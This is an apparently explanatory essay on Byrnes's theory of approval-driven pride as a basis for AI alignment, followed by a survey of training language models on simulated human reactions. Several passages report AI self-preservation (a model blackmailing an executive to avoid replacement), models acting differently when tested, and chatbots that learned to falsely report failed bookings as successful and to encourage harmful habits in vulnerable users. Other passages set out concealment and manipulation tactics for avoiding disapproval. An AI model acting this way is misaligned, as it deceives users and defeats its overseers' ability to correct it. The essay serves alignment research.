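According to Byrnes, people may reward themselves thousands of times a day by imagining how they look to others, mostly without noticing. He calls the resulting feeling pride. A traveller who tips for a cheerful goodbye has no reason to leave money for a waitress who won't find it until he has gone. With Approval Reward, he could enjoy imagining her goodbye.

Byrnes thinks a secret violation can feel wrong even to someone who doesn't believe anyone will find out, because it resembles earlier violations that ended badly. Similarly, someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious even though they know it can't escape. Byrnes admits that the effect might be very small.

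*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains why someone might not deceive a person whose approval they want. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking he was honest, he would win Hugh's approval later. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines how appalled Hugh would be by it now. This makes the plan feel bad, so Alex is less likely to carry it out, even if he is certain it would work.

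Byrnes takes the idea from Paul Christiano, who proposed AI systems that do only what their supervisors would approve of, and from a 2018 analysis by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximize a supervisor's future rating has a reason to manipulate the supervisor. An agent that instead judges each plan by what the supervisor would think of it today would give a low score to a plan to brainwash the supervisor. The "IDA" in the title is the training method that Christiano suggested for building such agents. Byrnes doesn't think that method would work, but offers human pride as evidence that the idea can work without it.

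Demski raised two problems, and both apply to the imagined Hugh. A supervisor can't inspect the millions of plans an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute, which may come to differ from the real supervisor. The substitute also knows only what the supervisor knows, so it can't judge a plan that relies on physics the supervisor has never heard of. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to solve either problem.

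One reader of the post asked what would correct imagined approval if it drifted away from what is really good. The reader couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the approval of fictional or historical characters. People in those fields seemed to want approval from the living. Byrnes replied that he only needs a few people to be motivated by imagined approval sometimes, because researchers could then study how the brain does it. This is a fair reply about whether pride is possible, but it doesn't answer the question about drift.

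Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that Alex is honest because Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out. To rule this out, Byrnes needs cases where discovery is impossible, and he describes one in *Reward Function Design* (2025). An all-powerful being offers to give your spouse a small bubble tea if you let it destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away for any human to observe. Nobody would ever know, but Byrnes says he would certainly refuse. The case shows restraint without an audience, though Sympathy Reward explains it at least as well as Approval Reward, because the thought of the dying aliens is itself painful.

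### Can anyone test the theory?

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain many behaviors, including status-seeking, blame-avoidance, fashion, and saving up for a car. In his view, someone saving for a car suffers now for a later benefit, but also feels proud of the plan while carrying it out. One reader objected that a concept that can explain this could explain almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicts that a rival theory doesn't.

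The objection has force, because Byrnes himself says that his theory and the theory that people always seek prestige predict more or less the same behaviour. He describes some cases where they differ, such as people who stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them. But if such a person may be imagining the approval of a historical figure or a cartoon character, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

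His account of sociopaths is easier to test. He proposes that bodily arousal multiplies the strength of the social rewards but not of most other drives, such as hunger. If he is right, people with unusually low arousal would care little about approval or sympathy but enjoy food as much as anyone else.

Another reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes accepted this and suggested that people first got angry at those who made their lives worse. Others would then have learned to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and getting angry at the right people would have become a way to win approval. Approval Reward can thus sustain enforcement, but something else has to start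 it, just as the agents of Vinitsky and colleagues needed a few random zaps.

### Whether an AI would have the drive already

For AI systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, the reward function contains only what programmers write, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write Approval Reward. He also sees little effort going into the problem. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximize it.

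Some readers thought the drive for approval might emerge without being built in. One suggested that asking what the community would approve of is an efficient rule of thumb in a world too complicated to model. That may be true, but approval would then be only a secondary reward, and would stop mattering to the agent once it was powerful enough to do without the community.

Byrnes thinks language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn to imitate people who have it. Whether this will last as they become more capable is disputed. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. If they do, this question becomes the most important one. He says his argument about scheming would apply to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He also notes that models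 trained this way on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated.

There is some evidence that language models act differently when they think they are being tested. In June 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4, acting as a company's email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research reported that making models more aware of being tested reduced their covert misbehaviour, and making them less aware increased it.

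These results fit the prediction that reinforcement teaches models to avoid getting caught, but they have other explanations. A model that recognizes a test may treat the blackmail as part of a story or work out which answer the testers want. Either way, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a model would behave unobserved.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether the drive is needed. It argues that an AI's motives can be quite unlike a person's, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a real opportunity to do something dangerous. This is a lower standard than Byrnes's, because it concerns only the situations the AI will meet. The paper admits that some risks remain, such as an AI with long-term goals finding a harmful plan that its principles happen not to forbid.

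### Building the drives into an AI

Byrnes turned from explaining the drives to designing them in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that programmers have already built a powerful, ruthless AI that learns as the brain does, and that they ask him what reward function to give it. He would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards that concern enemies.

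He wants both because each would be dangerous alone. An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward would discourage this, because people don't approve of being drugged against their will. An AI with only Approval Reward might flatter or brainwash people.

The design needs three ingredients:

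1. The AI must have concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. It could have similar emotions itself and learn the concepts from them, or programmers could let it watch people and then search its network for the concepts. Byrnes leans towards the search. He doubts that anyone could write the concepts by hand, because most of the work lies in connecting them to everything else in the world.
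2. The AI must use these concepts when it thinks about people. Programmers could build detectors for human faces and speech, and give the AI a small reward for paying attention to people.
3. These thoughts must trigger the social rewards. Watching videos could train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in the videos aren't thinking about the AI. For approval, it would have to talk with people who react to what it does.

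Programmers could also choose whose approval counts, by having the system recognize particular people. Parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

The first ingredient is the least developed. Byrnes says that a detailed model of human emotions would help, but that none exists and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

### Two routes to pride

Giving an AI Approval Reward doesn't determine what it will be proud of. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the person-first route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, and he becomes one to earn their approval, real or imagined. In the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud because he imagines how they would see him.

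Byrnes expects the person-first route to produce flattery, though it looks like the natural way to make an AI honest. Programmers would pick someone who values honesty, such as Hugh, and make the AI want his approval. The AI would then be rewarded whenever Hugh approved, even if it hadn't been honest, so the rewarded occasions would share his approval rather than honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across.

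Suppose the AI gives Hugh 100 answers. He approves of 60 that are true and welcome and 20 that are false but welcome, and he disapproves of 20 that are true but unwelcome. The rule that Hugh approves of true answers would predict his reaction correctly in 60 cases, while the rule that he approves of welcome answers would be right in all 100.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give the AI an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, hoping that it would come to admire clear, truthful people and take pride in being like them. The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". People would ask it how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and it would tell them its conclusions even if they didn't want to hear them.

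The weak point is the step from a love of understanding to a commitment to honesty with others. A spy can hate being confused and still deceive people. Byrnes thinks that some "cross-talk" in the brain makes people feel that others share their enthusiasms, but he is unsure how it works and says it is important to find out. He admits that much of his evidence is his own temperament. He also warns in his post on scheming that a drive for curiosity, the drive he wants to start from, makes an AI harder to control.

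He wouldn't drop the person-first approach entirely. The AI needs to care about real people if it is to share its insights with them, and wanting their approval can support good things such as respect for democratic fairness. The two kinds of pride would have to balance each other, but he doesn't say how to measure the balance.

### When the chance of being caught reaches zero

A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to deceive people with no risk of discovery. Whether imagined approval would still restrain it depends on whether the imagined disapproval shrinks with that risk. The table compares three agents that can break the earlier rule, gaining 1 point but losing 10 if someone notices. The first fears only this penalty. The other two also lose points from imagined disapproval when they break the rule. One loses 10 points times the chance of being caught, and the other loses 2 points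 whatever that chance is.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty only | With disapproval that fades | With disapproval fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At 20%, the two kinds of disapproval can't be told apart. At zero, only the fixed kind still prevents the violation.

Byrnes argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI, the pessimist argues, could think of lies that nobody could ever discover, and would then no longer imagine getting caught.

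The optimist answers that this misdescribes the feeling. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. He fears failing by his own standard. People also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and they can't hide from a cartoon character or brainwash it. A reader wondered whether this confidence is as independent as it feels, since someone sure of being right may also expect others to agree eventually.

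The pessimist next argues that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and shame, because people who are isolated or have unchecked power over others often become unstable or behave badly. As a counterexample, the optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, especially as Byrnes says that Lee's power was not absolute. Byrnes concludes that restraint can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's pride develops mainly by the desire-first route.

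In the table, even fixed disapproval stops a violation worth 1 point but not one worth 3. Balogh's veto on harmful actions would also stop the larger violation, whereas Byrnes relies on the drives having the right relative strengths. He argues that some setting for Sympathy Reward must work, because an extremely weak drive would do nothing and an extremely strong one would overwhelm everything else. But as the pessimist in his own text says, this isn't much help if nobody knows the setting.

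The AI might also get around its pride gradually. If Sympathy Reward made it want a world of constant bliss and Approval Reward made it respect social norms, it could slowly shift the norms until people approved of such a world. Byrnes's optimist replies that an AI proud of its good influence would notice and object to this pattern. That could happen, but only if the AI took pride in the long-term effects of its actions as well as in the actions themselves.

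One reader preferred making AI systems risk-averse, so that they would choose a modest but certain payment over a gamble on taking control. Byrnes replied that this works only while people control what the AI can get, because an AI that can take what it wants without risk has no reason to accept their offers. The reader disagreed, but accepted that Byrnes had found a real flaw. Like the fading disapproval in the table, risk aversion restrains an AI only as long as the AI might fail.

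### Whether to keep updating the reactions

If pride needs real contact, as the pessimist claims, the result is what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". An AI with social drives would learn from labels, such as people's reactions, to feel good or bad about certain thoughts. Its designers would have to decide whether those feelings should keep changing.

Suppose the AI has learned to feel bad about deceiving people, and then discovers a method of persuasion that nobody recognizes as deceptive. If it keeps learning from people's reactions, it will learn from their pleased faces that the method is fine. As new technology and new situations arise, the labels will eventually stop matching what its designers intended.

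If the AI's feelings stop changing while it goes on learning about the world, its idea of what a person is, or what counts as a lie, may change so much that the old feelings no longer apply to the right things. Balogh's simulated child had a small version of this problem when the mother's rule was wrong.

Byrnes finds both options unacceptable and says he used to keep rejecting each plan because of one and then its replacement because of the other. He now thinks the dilemma is a fact of life, since human societies face it too, and that the AI should mostly keep updating, as people do. His truth-seeking AI would postpone only part of the problem. It would give advice before the most disruptive technologies existed, but hard thinking about philosophy can change an AI's concepts without any new technology.

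He also hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values it already has. A reader suggested that the AI could predict where a series of changes to itself would lead, and reject any that would end in something it now thinks terrible, such as torture. The reader added that the AI would also need some motive to defer to people's feedback, or it might defend whatever odd values it started with.

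## Language models trained on simulated human reactions

Byrnes would have an AI learn approval by talking with people who react to what it does. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of conversations, and few people would volunteer to talk with a model that is still bad at conversation, so researchers often use a second language model to play the person.

A second model receives a character, a situation and usually a private goal. It reads what the model in training writes and answers as that character might. The second model or a separate judge then numerically scores the reaction, for example by rating how the character now feels, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

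### Where the reward is

Most of these social rewards are not strictly intrinsic, because the agent doesn't compute them itself. The simulated person and the judge are part of the training process, and developers release the model without them. The released model keeps the behaviors rewarded in training, but it receives no reward when it pleases a real user. The simulated reaction is also usually the whole reward, rather than an addition to the reward for another task. The method resembles RLHF in both respects, but uses a program instead of human raters.

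After release, a language model trained on simulated reactions has no internal reward to learn from, unlike Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent. If later training on another task makes the model less considerate, no social reward counteracts the change. The model may still predict how a user will react while it composes a reply, but that prediction is part of its policy, and the model receives no reward for acting on it.

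### A simulated society

An early version of the idea used a group of simulated people. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, placed 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid and gave them controversial questions. One agent answered a question, nearby agents rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the first agent revised its answer. Separate observers scored the answers on how well they fitted social values and how engaging they were.

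The researchers collected 169,000 training examples from three such societies and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters in three stages. It learned to prefer highly rated answers, then to criticize answers, and finally to respond to a bad answer with criticism and a better one. In the first and last stages, the ratings determined how strongly training separated good answers from bad ones:

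loss = L(best) + 0.2 × Σ max(L(best) − L(other) + M × (rating of best − rating of other), 0)

L is lower for answers the model is more likely to give, and M is a constant. If the best answer is rated 7 and another is rated 4, the second part of the loss disappears only when L for the worse answer exceeds L for the best answer by at least 3M. The model therefore learns from how far apart the ratings are as well as from which answer was rated highest.

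Human raters scored the trained model's answers at 7.35 out of 10 on ordinary questions, compared with 5.49 for the model it started from and 7.72 for ChatGPT. On an adversarial version of the test, it scored 8.23, up from 2.52. Part of that gain came from training on the test's format. The test added a bad answer to the end of each question, and the third stage of training had used questions followed by bad answers. Without that stage, the model scored 6.59.

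One model may be enough to simulate a society. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-Based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang et al. (2024) had one model play every person affected by a request, then trained it on the results. In 875 user ratings, their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 at matching human values.

### Rewarding a simulated person's mood

The model in Liu and colleagues' study learned from recorded interactions. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues made the simulated person part of the training loop. Each simulated person has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. Training repeats these steps:

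1. The simulated person describes a problem.
2. The model replies.
3. The simulated person works out how the reply made them feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers.
4. The conversation continues for up to ten turns, ending early if the score falls to 0.
5. The model receives the final emotion score divided by 100 as its reward for the whole conversation.

A conversation in which the person's mood falls from 50 to 20 and then rises to 80 therefore receives a reward of 0.8, the same as one in which their mood rises steadily to 80.

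The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 scenarios, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Some versions had to write a private plan before each reply, covering what to say and how to say it. The table also gives results for everyday chat, which was not part of the training.

| Model | Emotional support score | Conversations ending with a score below 10 | Everyday chat score |
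|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no plan | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with plan | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no plan | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with plan | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version gained 66 points on the emotional support test and came close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leading model on that test. In everyday chat it gained 24 points and stayed well behind Gemini's 83.3. It lost little ability in mathematics.

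Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator reaches each score through explicit reasoning about the character. This makes the score traceable, but it doesn't establish that a real person would feel the same. Earlier work found that the scores correlated strongly with a standard questionnaire about relationships, but that correlation may weaken once a model has been trained to raise the scores. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated people in both training and testing, so the results are good evidence that the trained model learned to comfort DeepSeek-V3's characters, but much weaker evidence that it would comfort real people.

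Training with a more demanding simulated person produced worse results. This simulated person accepted 33% of the model's conversational strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings. Models trained with it scored 66.4 with a plan and only 19.8 without. They also did worse when tested on the demanding characters. If nearly every early attempt fails, the model has few successes to learn from.

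### Scoring each remark

A reward for the whole conversation doesn't identify which remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in Sotopia, a collection of role-playing scenarios in which two agents pursue private goals, such as reaching a deal or persuading a friend. The partner responds, and another model, GPT-4o, does the scoring.

GPT-4o first rates how fully the agent achieved its goal, G, out of 10. It then reads the complete conversation and gives each remark a share of the credit, A, between 0 and 1:

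score for a remark = G × A

A remark with a credit of 0.5 scores 4.5 in a conversation rated 9 and 1.5 in one rated 3. GPT-4o scores remarks in the same way for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge. The method rescales each of the three kinds of score to run from 0 to 1, then averages them. The rescaling has to use the lowest and highest scores from many conversations, because G multiplies every score in a conversation and would cancel out if each conversation were rescaled separately. The best remark in a failed negotiation would then get the same score as the best remark in a successful one.

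A separate reward model learns to predict these averages from the conversation up to that point, and the agent trains on its predictions. The agent did much better when GPT-4o read the full conversation before judging each remark. It scored 7.81 for achieving its goals in the hardest scenarios, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o knew only what had come before the remark. The agent had already scored 6.76 by imitating GPT-4o's conversations.

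The researchers also asked people to judge the results:

| Training method | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and learning from its own best conversations | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human judges also rated the full method best, but their ratings rose by only 0.48 points, about half the 0.97-point rise in GPT-4o's ratings. Most of the rise in human ratings came from the goal reward. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards, the part of the method that most resembles a social reward, raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points but human ratings by only 0.09.

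GPT-4o was better at scoring individual remarks. On 20 conversations, the average correlation between its scores and those of four human annotators was about 0.71, compared with about 0.82 among the annotators themselves.

Yu and colleagues argue that the agent didn't merely learn to satisfy one judge, since its goal scores also rose with five different partners and five different judges. But the gain varied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, it was only 0.17 points over imitation, and the average over all seven of Sotopia's measures fell. While the agent got better at reaching its goals, it got worse at keeping secrets, a measure left out of its reward. Across all scenarios, its secrecy score dropped from −0.09 to −0.61, and to −1.31 when the goal counted double.

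*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) splits the reward further. It has the model choose a strategy before each reply and rewards the strategy and the reply separately. The aim is for the model to understand the situation instead of learning phrases that happen to score well.

### Social rewards in the prompt

An agent can also receive social rewards while it is in use, without any change to its weights. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) put 30 agents, all running GPT-4o mini, on a simulated social network to discuss climate change. In each of 15 rounds, an agent took three actions, such as posting, commenting or sending a private message, and voted on what others had written. Each agent's prompt included its reward from the previous round, and the agent planned its next actions to earn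 more.

This comes closer to an intrinsic reward than the training methods do, because the reward is present when the agent decides what to do, although the simulation still calculates it. The five kinds of reward cover contact with others, new information, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. The reward for emotional support, for example, is the average friendliness of the messages an agent receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that receives no messages gets 0, the same score as an agent that receives only hostile ones.

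The self-presentation reward combines posting with approval:

reward = (1 − β) × share of actions that are posts + β × approval

approval = ½ × (1 + tanh(net likes per post / number of other agents))

The tanh function flattens extreme values. Approval is 0.88 if all 29 other agents like every post, 0.12 if they all dislike every post, and 0.5 if the agent posts nothing. With β at 0.5, three universally disliked posts earn 0.56, while staying silent earns 0.25. If β is below about 0.72, an agent earns more by posting than by staying silent even when everyone dislikes its posts, though popular posts would earn it more.

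Rewards generally rose over the 15 rounds. Agents most easily earned rewards for seeking information, which they could do alone, and had the most difficulty earning those for contact and coordination, which depended on others' choices. A "coach" that gave tips sped up some early learning but made only a modest difference by the end. The experiment was small, and rising rewards don't establish that the agents treated one another better.

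### Following norms among other agents

Of the work from 2026, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to rewarding agents for their peers' reactions. It placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. When any of the six to ten agents present, including the newcomer, broke the norm, a red X that all of them could see appeared on the offender. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, and then had to finish a task in new episodes without breaking the norm.

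Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The best human performances averaged 88%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm.

The models learned mostly from being sanctioned themselves, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep away from members of other groups. It watched others come close 173 times without being sanctioned, but gave up the belief only when it broke the real norm itself. It was better at telling norms from habits than the newcomers that Wynn and colleagues tested. When the background agents also had an irrelevant habit, it never mistook the habit for the norm.

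Rewarding agents directly for avoiding sanctions worked badly. The researchers trained small networks from scratch, one for each norm, with a penalty for every sanction and collision. One type finished all its tasks without penalties but only 10.7% with them, perhaps because an agent that hardly moves is rarely sanctioned.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on separate exercises and tested it on norms it hadn't seen. Practice at choosing permitted actions gave it a success rate of 2.0%, and practice at judging others' actions gave it 0%. The two together raised its success rate from 0% before training to 13.7%, or seven successes in 51 episodes (three for each of 17 test norms). Vinitsky and colleagues' agents similarly learn both to avoid sanctions and to judge whom to sanction. But the model trained on both exercises still learned almost nothing from watching others.

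Li and colleagues measure compliance, not cooperation in a social dilemma. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) comes somewhat closer, using a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Its reinforcement learning agents received extra rewards for predictable outcomes, "value alignment" and "advantage awareness". They coordinated about as well as language models whose prompts described the same principles, while agents with only the task reward did worse. These agents were not language models, so the result supports adding social terms to a reward but provides little evidence about training language models on their peers' reactions. In Sotopia, too, the agent's main reward is for reaching its own goal, and good relations partly help it do so.

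### How closely simulated people match real ones

All of these training methods assume that the simulated reactions resemble real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 451 people and 31 simulators. Both groups played airline or shop customers dealing with the same AI agent on the same 165 tasks, and then rated the service.

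For each kind of behaviour, the researchers compared how common it was among simulated and real customers:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate / (simulated rate + real rate)

If people expressed annoyance in 20% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 40. The overall index averages six parts: four for behaviour, one for whether the agent succeeds equally often with human and simulated customers, and one for whether their ratings agree. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other.

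The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly adapted when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would object. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings, which matter most for a reward, differed from people's by an average of 26% of the scale, whereas different groups of people differed by about 3%. Simulated customers also gave more uniformly positive feedback than people did, which weakens the incentive to improve. If people would rate a poor reply 3 and a good one 8, but a simulator rates them 7 and 8, the gain from improving the reply shrinks from 5 points to 1. Adding the same bonus to every rating would do no harm, because the best reply would still be rated highest.

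The people were also acting out assigned roles, so the real gap may be larger. A customer whose own flight has been cancelled might be angrier than a paid volunteer playing one.

### Whether the gains hold with real people

The most direct test is to train models with different simulated users and then let people talk to them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with 283 participants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and the other was trained on the human side of real chatbot conversations. Two judge models scored the assistant's conversations in both cases, so only the simulated user's behaviour differed.

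| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the learned user, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the learned user, against the one trained with the role-player | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player earned higher rewards during training, but people liked it no better than the original. They liked the assistant trained with the learned user moderately more than the original. The gain was larger on an automated test, where that assistant beat the original 68.4% of the time. On this test, the improvement was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and using a bigger model as the learned user helped further, though using a bigger role-player did not.

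This result is in some tension with that of Zhou and colleagues, whose index scored simulators specially trained to imitate people below the best general models. One such simulator, UserLM-8B, was trained on real chatbot conversations much as the learned user was, and it scored only 62.0. UserLM-8B is a small model, and playing an airline customer with fixed instructions is unlike ordinary chat. Still, a simulator's resemblance to people on one task may not predict well how useful it is for training on another.

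The study also did not test whether simulated feelings are accurate, because its reward came from judges who knew what the user wanted. An emotion score like RLVER's needs a separate trial with people, ideally people with real problems. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes encouraging results from UserRL, a system that trained a mid-sized model with simulated users on tasks such as persuasion and travel planning. The model outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with people confirmed the gain.

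Better simulators would help. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge criticizes each of the simulator's attempts to act like a person, and the simulator learns from both the first attempt and a revised one. But the judge is also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes about how people behave. Suh and colleagues found that developers can check an assistant before recruiting anyone by testing it with a simulated user it didn't train with. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse when tested with the learned user, while the assistant trained with the learned user did well with both.

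## How agents game social rewards

Suh and colleagues' assistant earned more reward by training with a role-player, but real people liked it no better than before. This is a mild case of reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The designers may well not understand it, because a good hack looks like success. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up.

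A social reward also depends on an audience, which gives the agent more to exploit than the task itself.

### Four ways to avoid disapproval

Suppose a robot loses reward when its owner disapproves of it. It can avoid the loss by being careful with the vases, or it can avoid the disapproval in other ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| What the audience sees (concealment) | The robot hides the broken vase |
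| What the audience believes or wants (manipulation) | The robot persuades its owner that the vase was ugly |
| Who is in the audience (choosing flatterers) | The robot works only for owners who never complain |
| The agent's own prediction (exploiting errors in its model) | The robot breaks the one kind of vase that its model wrongly predicts nobody will miss |

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much an agent can gain from concealment. The agent again expects disapproval with probability 0.8 if it defects and 0.1 if it cooperates, and β is 3.

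| Move against a cooperator | Points | Chance of disapproval | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Defect openly | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Defect and hide it | 5 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

Defecting openly loses the agent 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points through extra disapproval, slightly more than the 2 points it gains. If hiding lowers the chance of disapproval from 0.8 to 0.3, the loss is only 0.6 points, so the agent comes out 1.4 points ahead by defecting. It would give up as much as 1.4 points for a way to hide this well. Even slight concealment is enough to make defection worthwhile, since the chance of disapproval only has to fall below about 0.77.

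A designer could respond by raising β to 12, which makes the hidden defector's extra penalty 2.4 and cooperation the better choice again. But a higher β also gives the agent more reason to hide better, and if it can reduce the chance of disapproval to 0.1, no β is high enough to make cooperation better. Byrnes's argument about getting caught concerns an agent that waits for unobserved moments rather than one that creates them, as this agent does.

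The agent calculates the same reward whether it talks people out of objecting, finds observers who don't mind, or wrongly predicts a 30% chance of objection when the true chance is 80%. After concealment, manipulation or a careful choice of audience, people really do object only 30% of the time, so the agent's predictions are accurate. A designer who compares predictions with reactions will therefore find a problem only when the agent's model is wrong, as it was for Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent.

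### Learning which users to exploit

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

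| Situation | What the simulated users liked | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip or table | Hearing nothing about an error they couldn't see | To say that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Having tried it | To leave out the risks |
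| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant is a clear case of concealment because users never saw the failed attempt. It also learned to talk people out of the trip after a failure, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In real life, most people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction probably wouldn't reward it for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy test so that only some of the users would. Even when these "gameable" users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

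In that test, a short note about each user hinted at whether they were gullible. But the chatbot also learned to tell the groups apart when the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, half of the users were gameable and both groups opened with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

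The problem is hard to find when a chatbot targets only some users. If it misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and testers who don't resemble those users may never see the misbehavior. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

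The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in ordinary safety training data. Even at 75% of the data, this did little to make the therapy chatbot less harmful, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Reading the chatbot's private reasoning was not a reliable check either, because the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice there as being for the user's own good.

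These experiments show that a simple training method can find a weakness in the feedback and exploit it selectively. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments don't measure how common such users are. The researchers told the simulated users what to like, the booking tool always failed, and people who tried something harmful always enjoyed it.

Paid raters are safer than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This lack of information also prevents it from adapting to a user for good reasons.

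### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people, who each read two messages and chose the one they preferred. Nobody told this audience to reward bad behaviour. Training made each model more likely to write messages like the one most of the audience chose. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each person thought of the messages.

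The table gives results for that version. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the original. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims.

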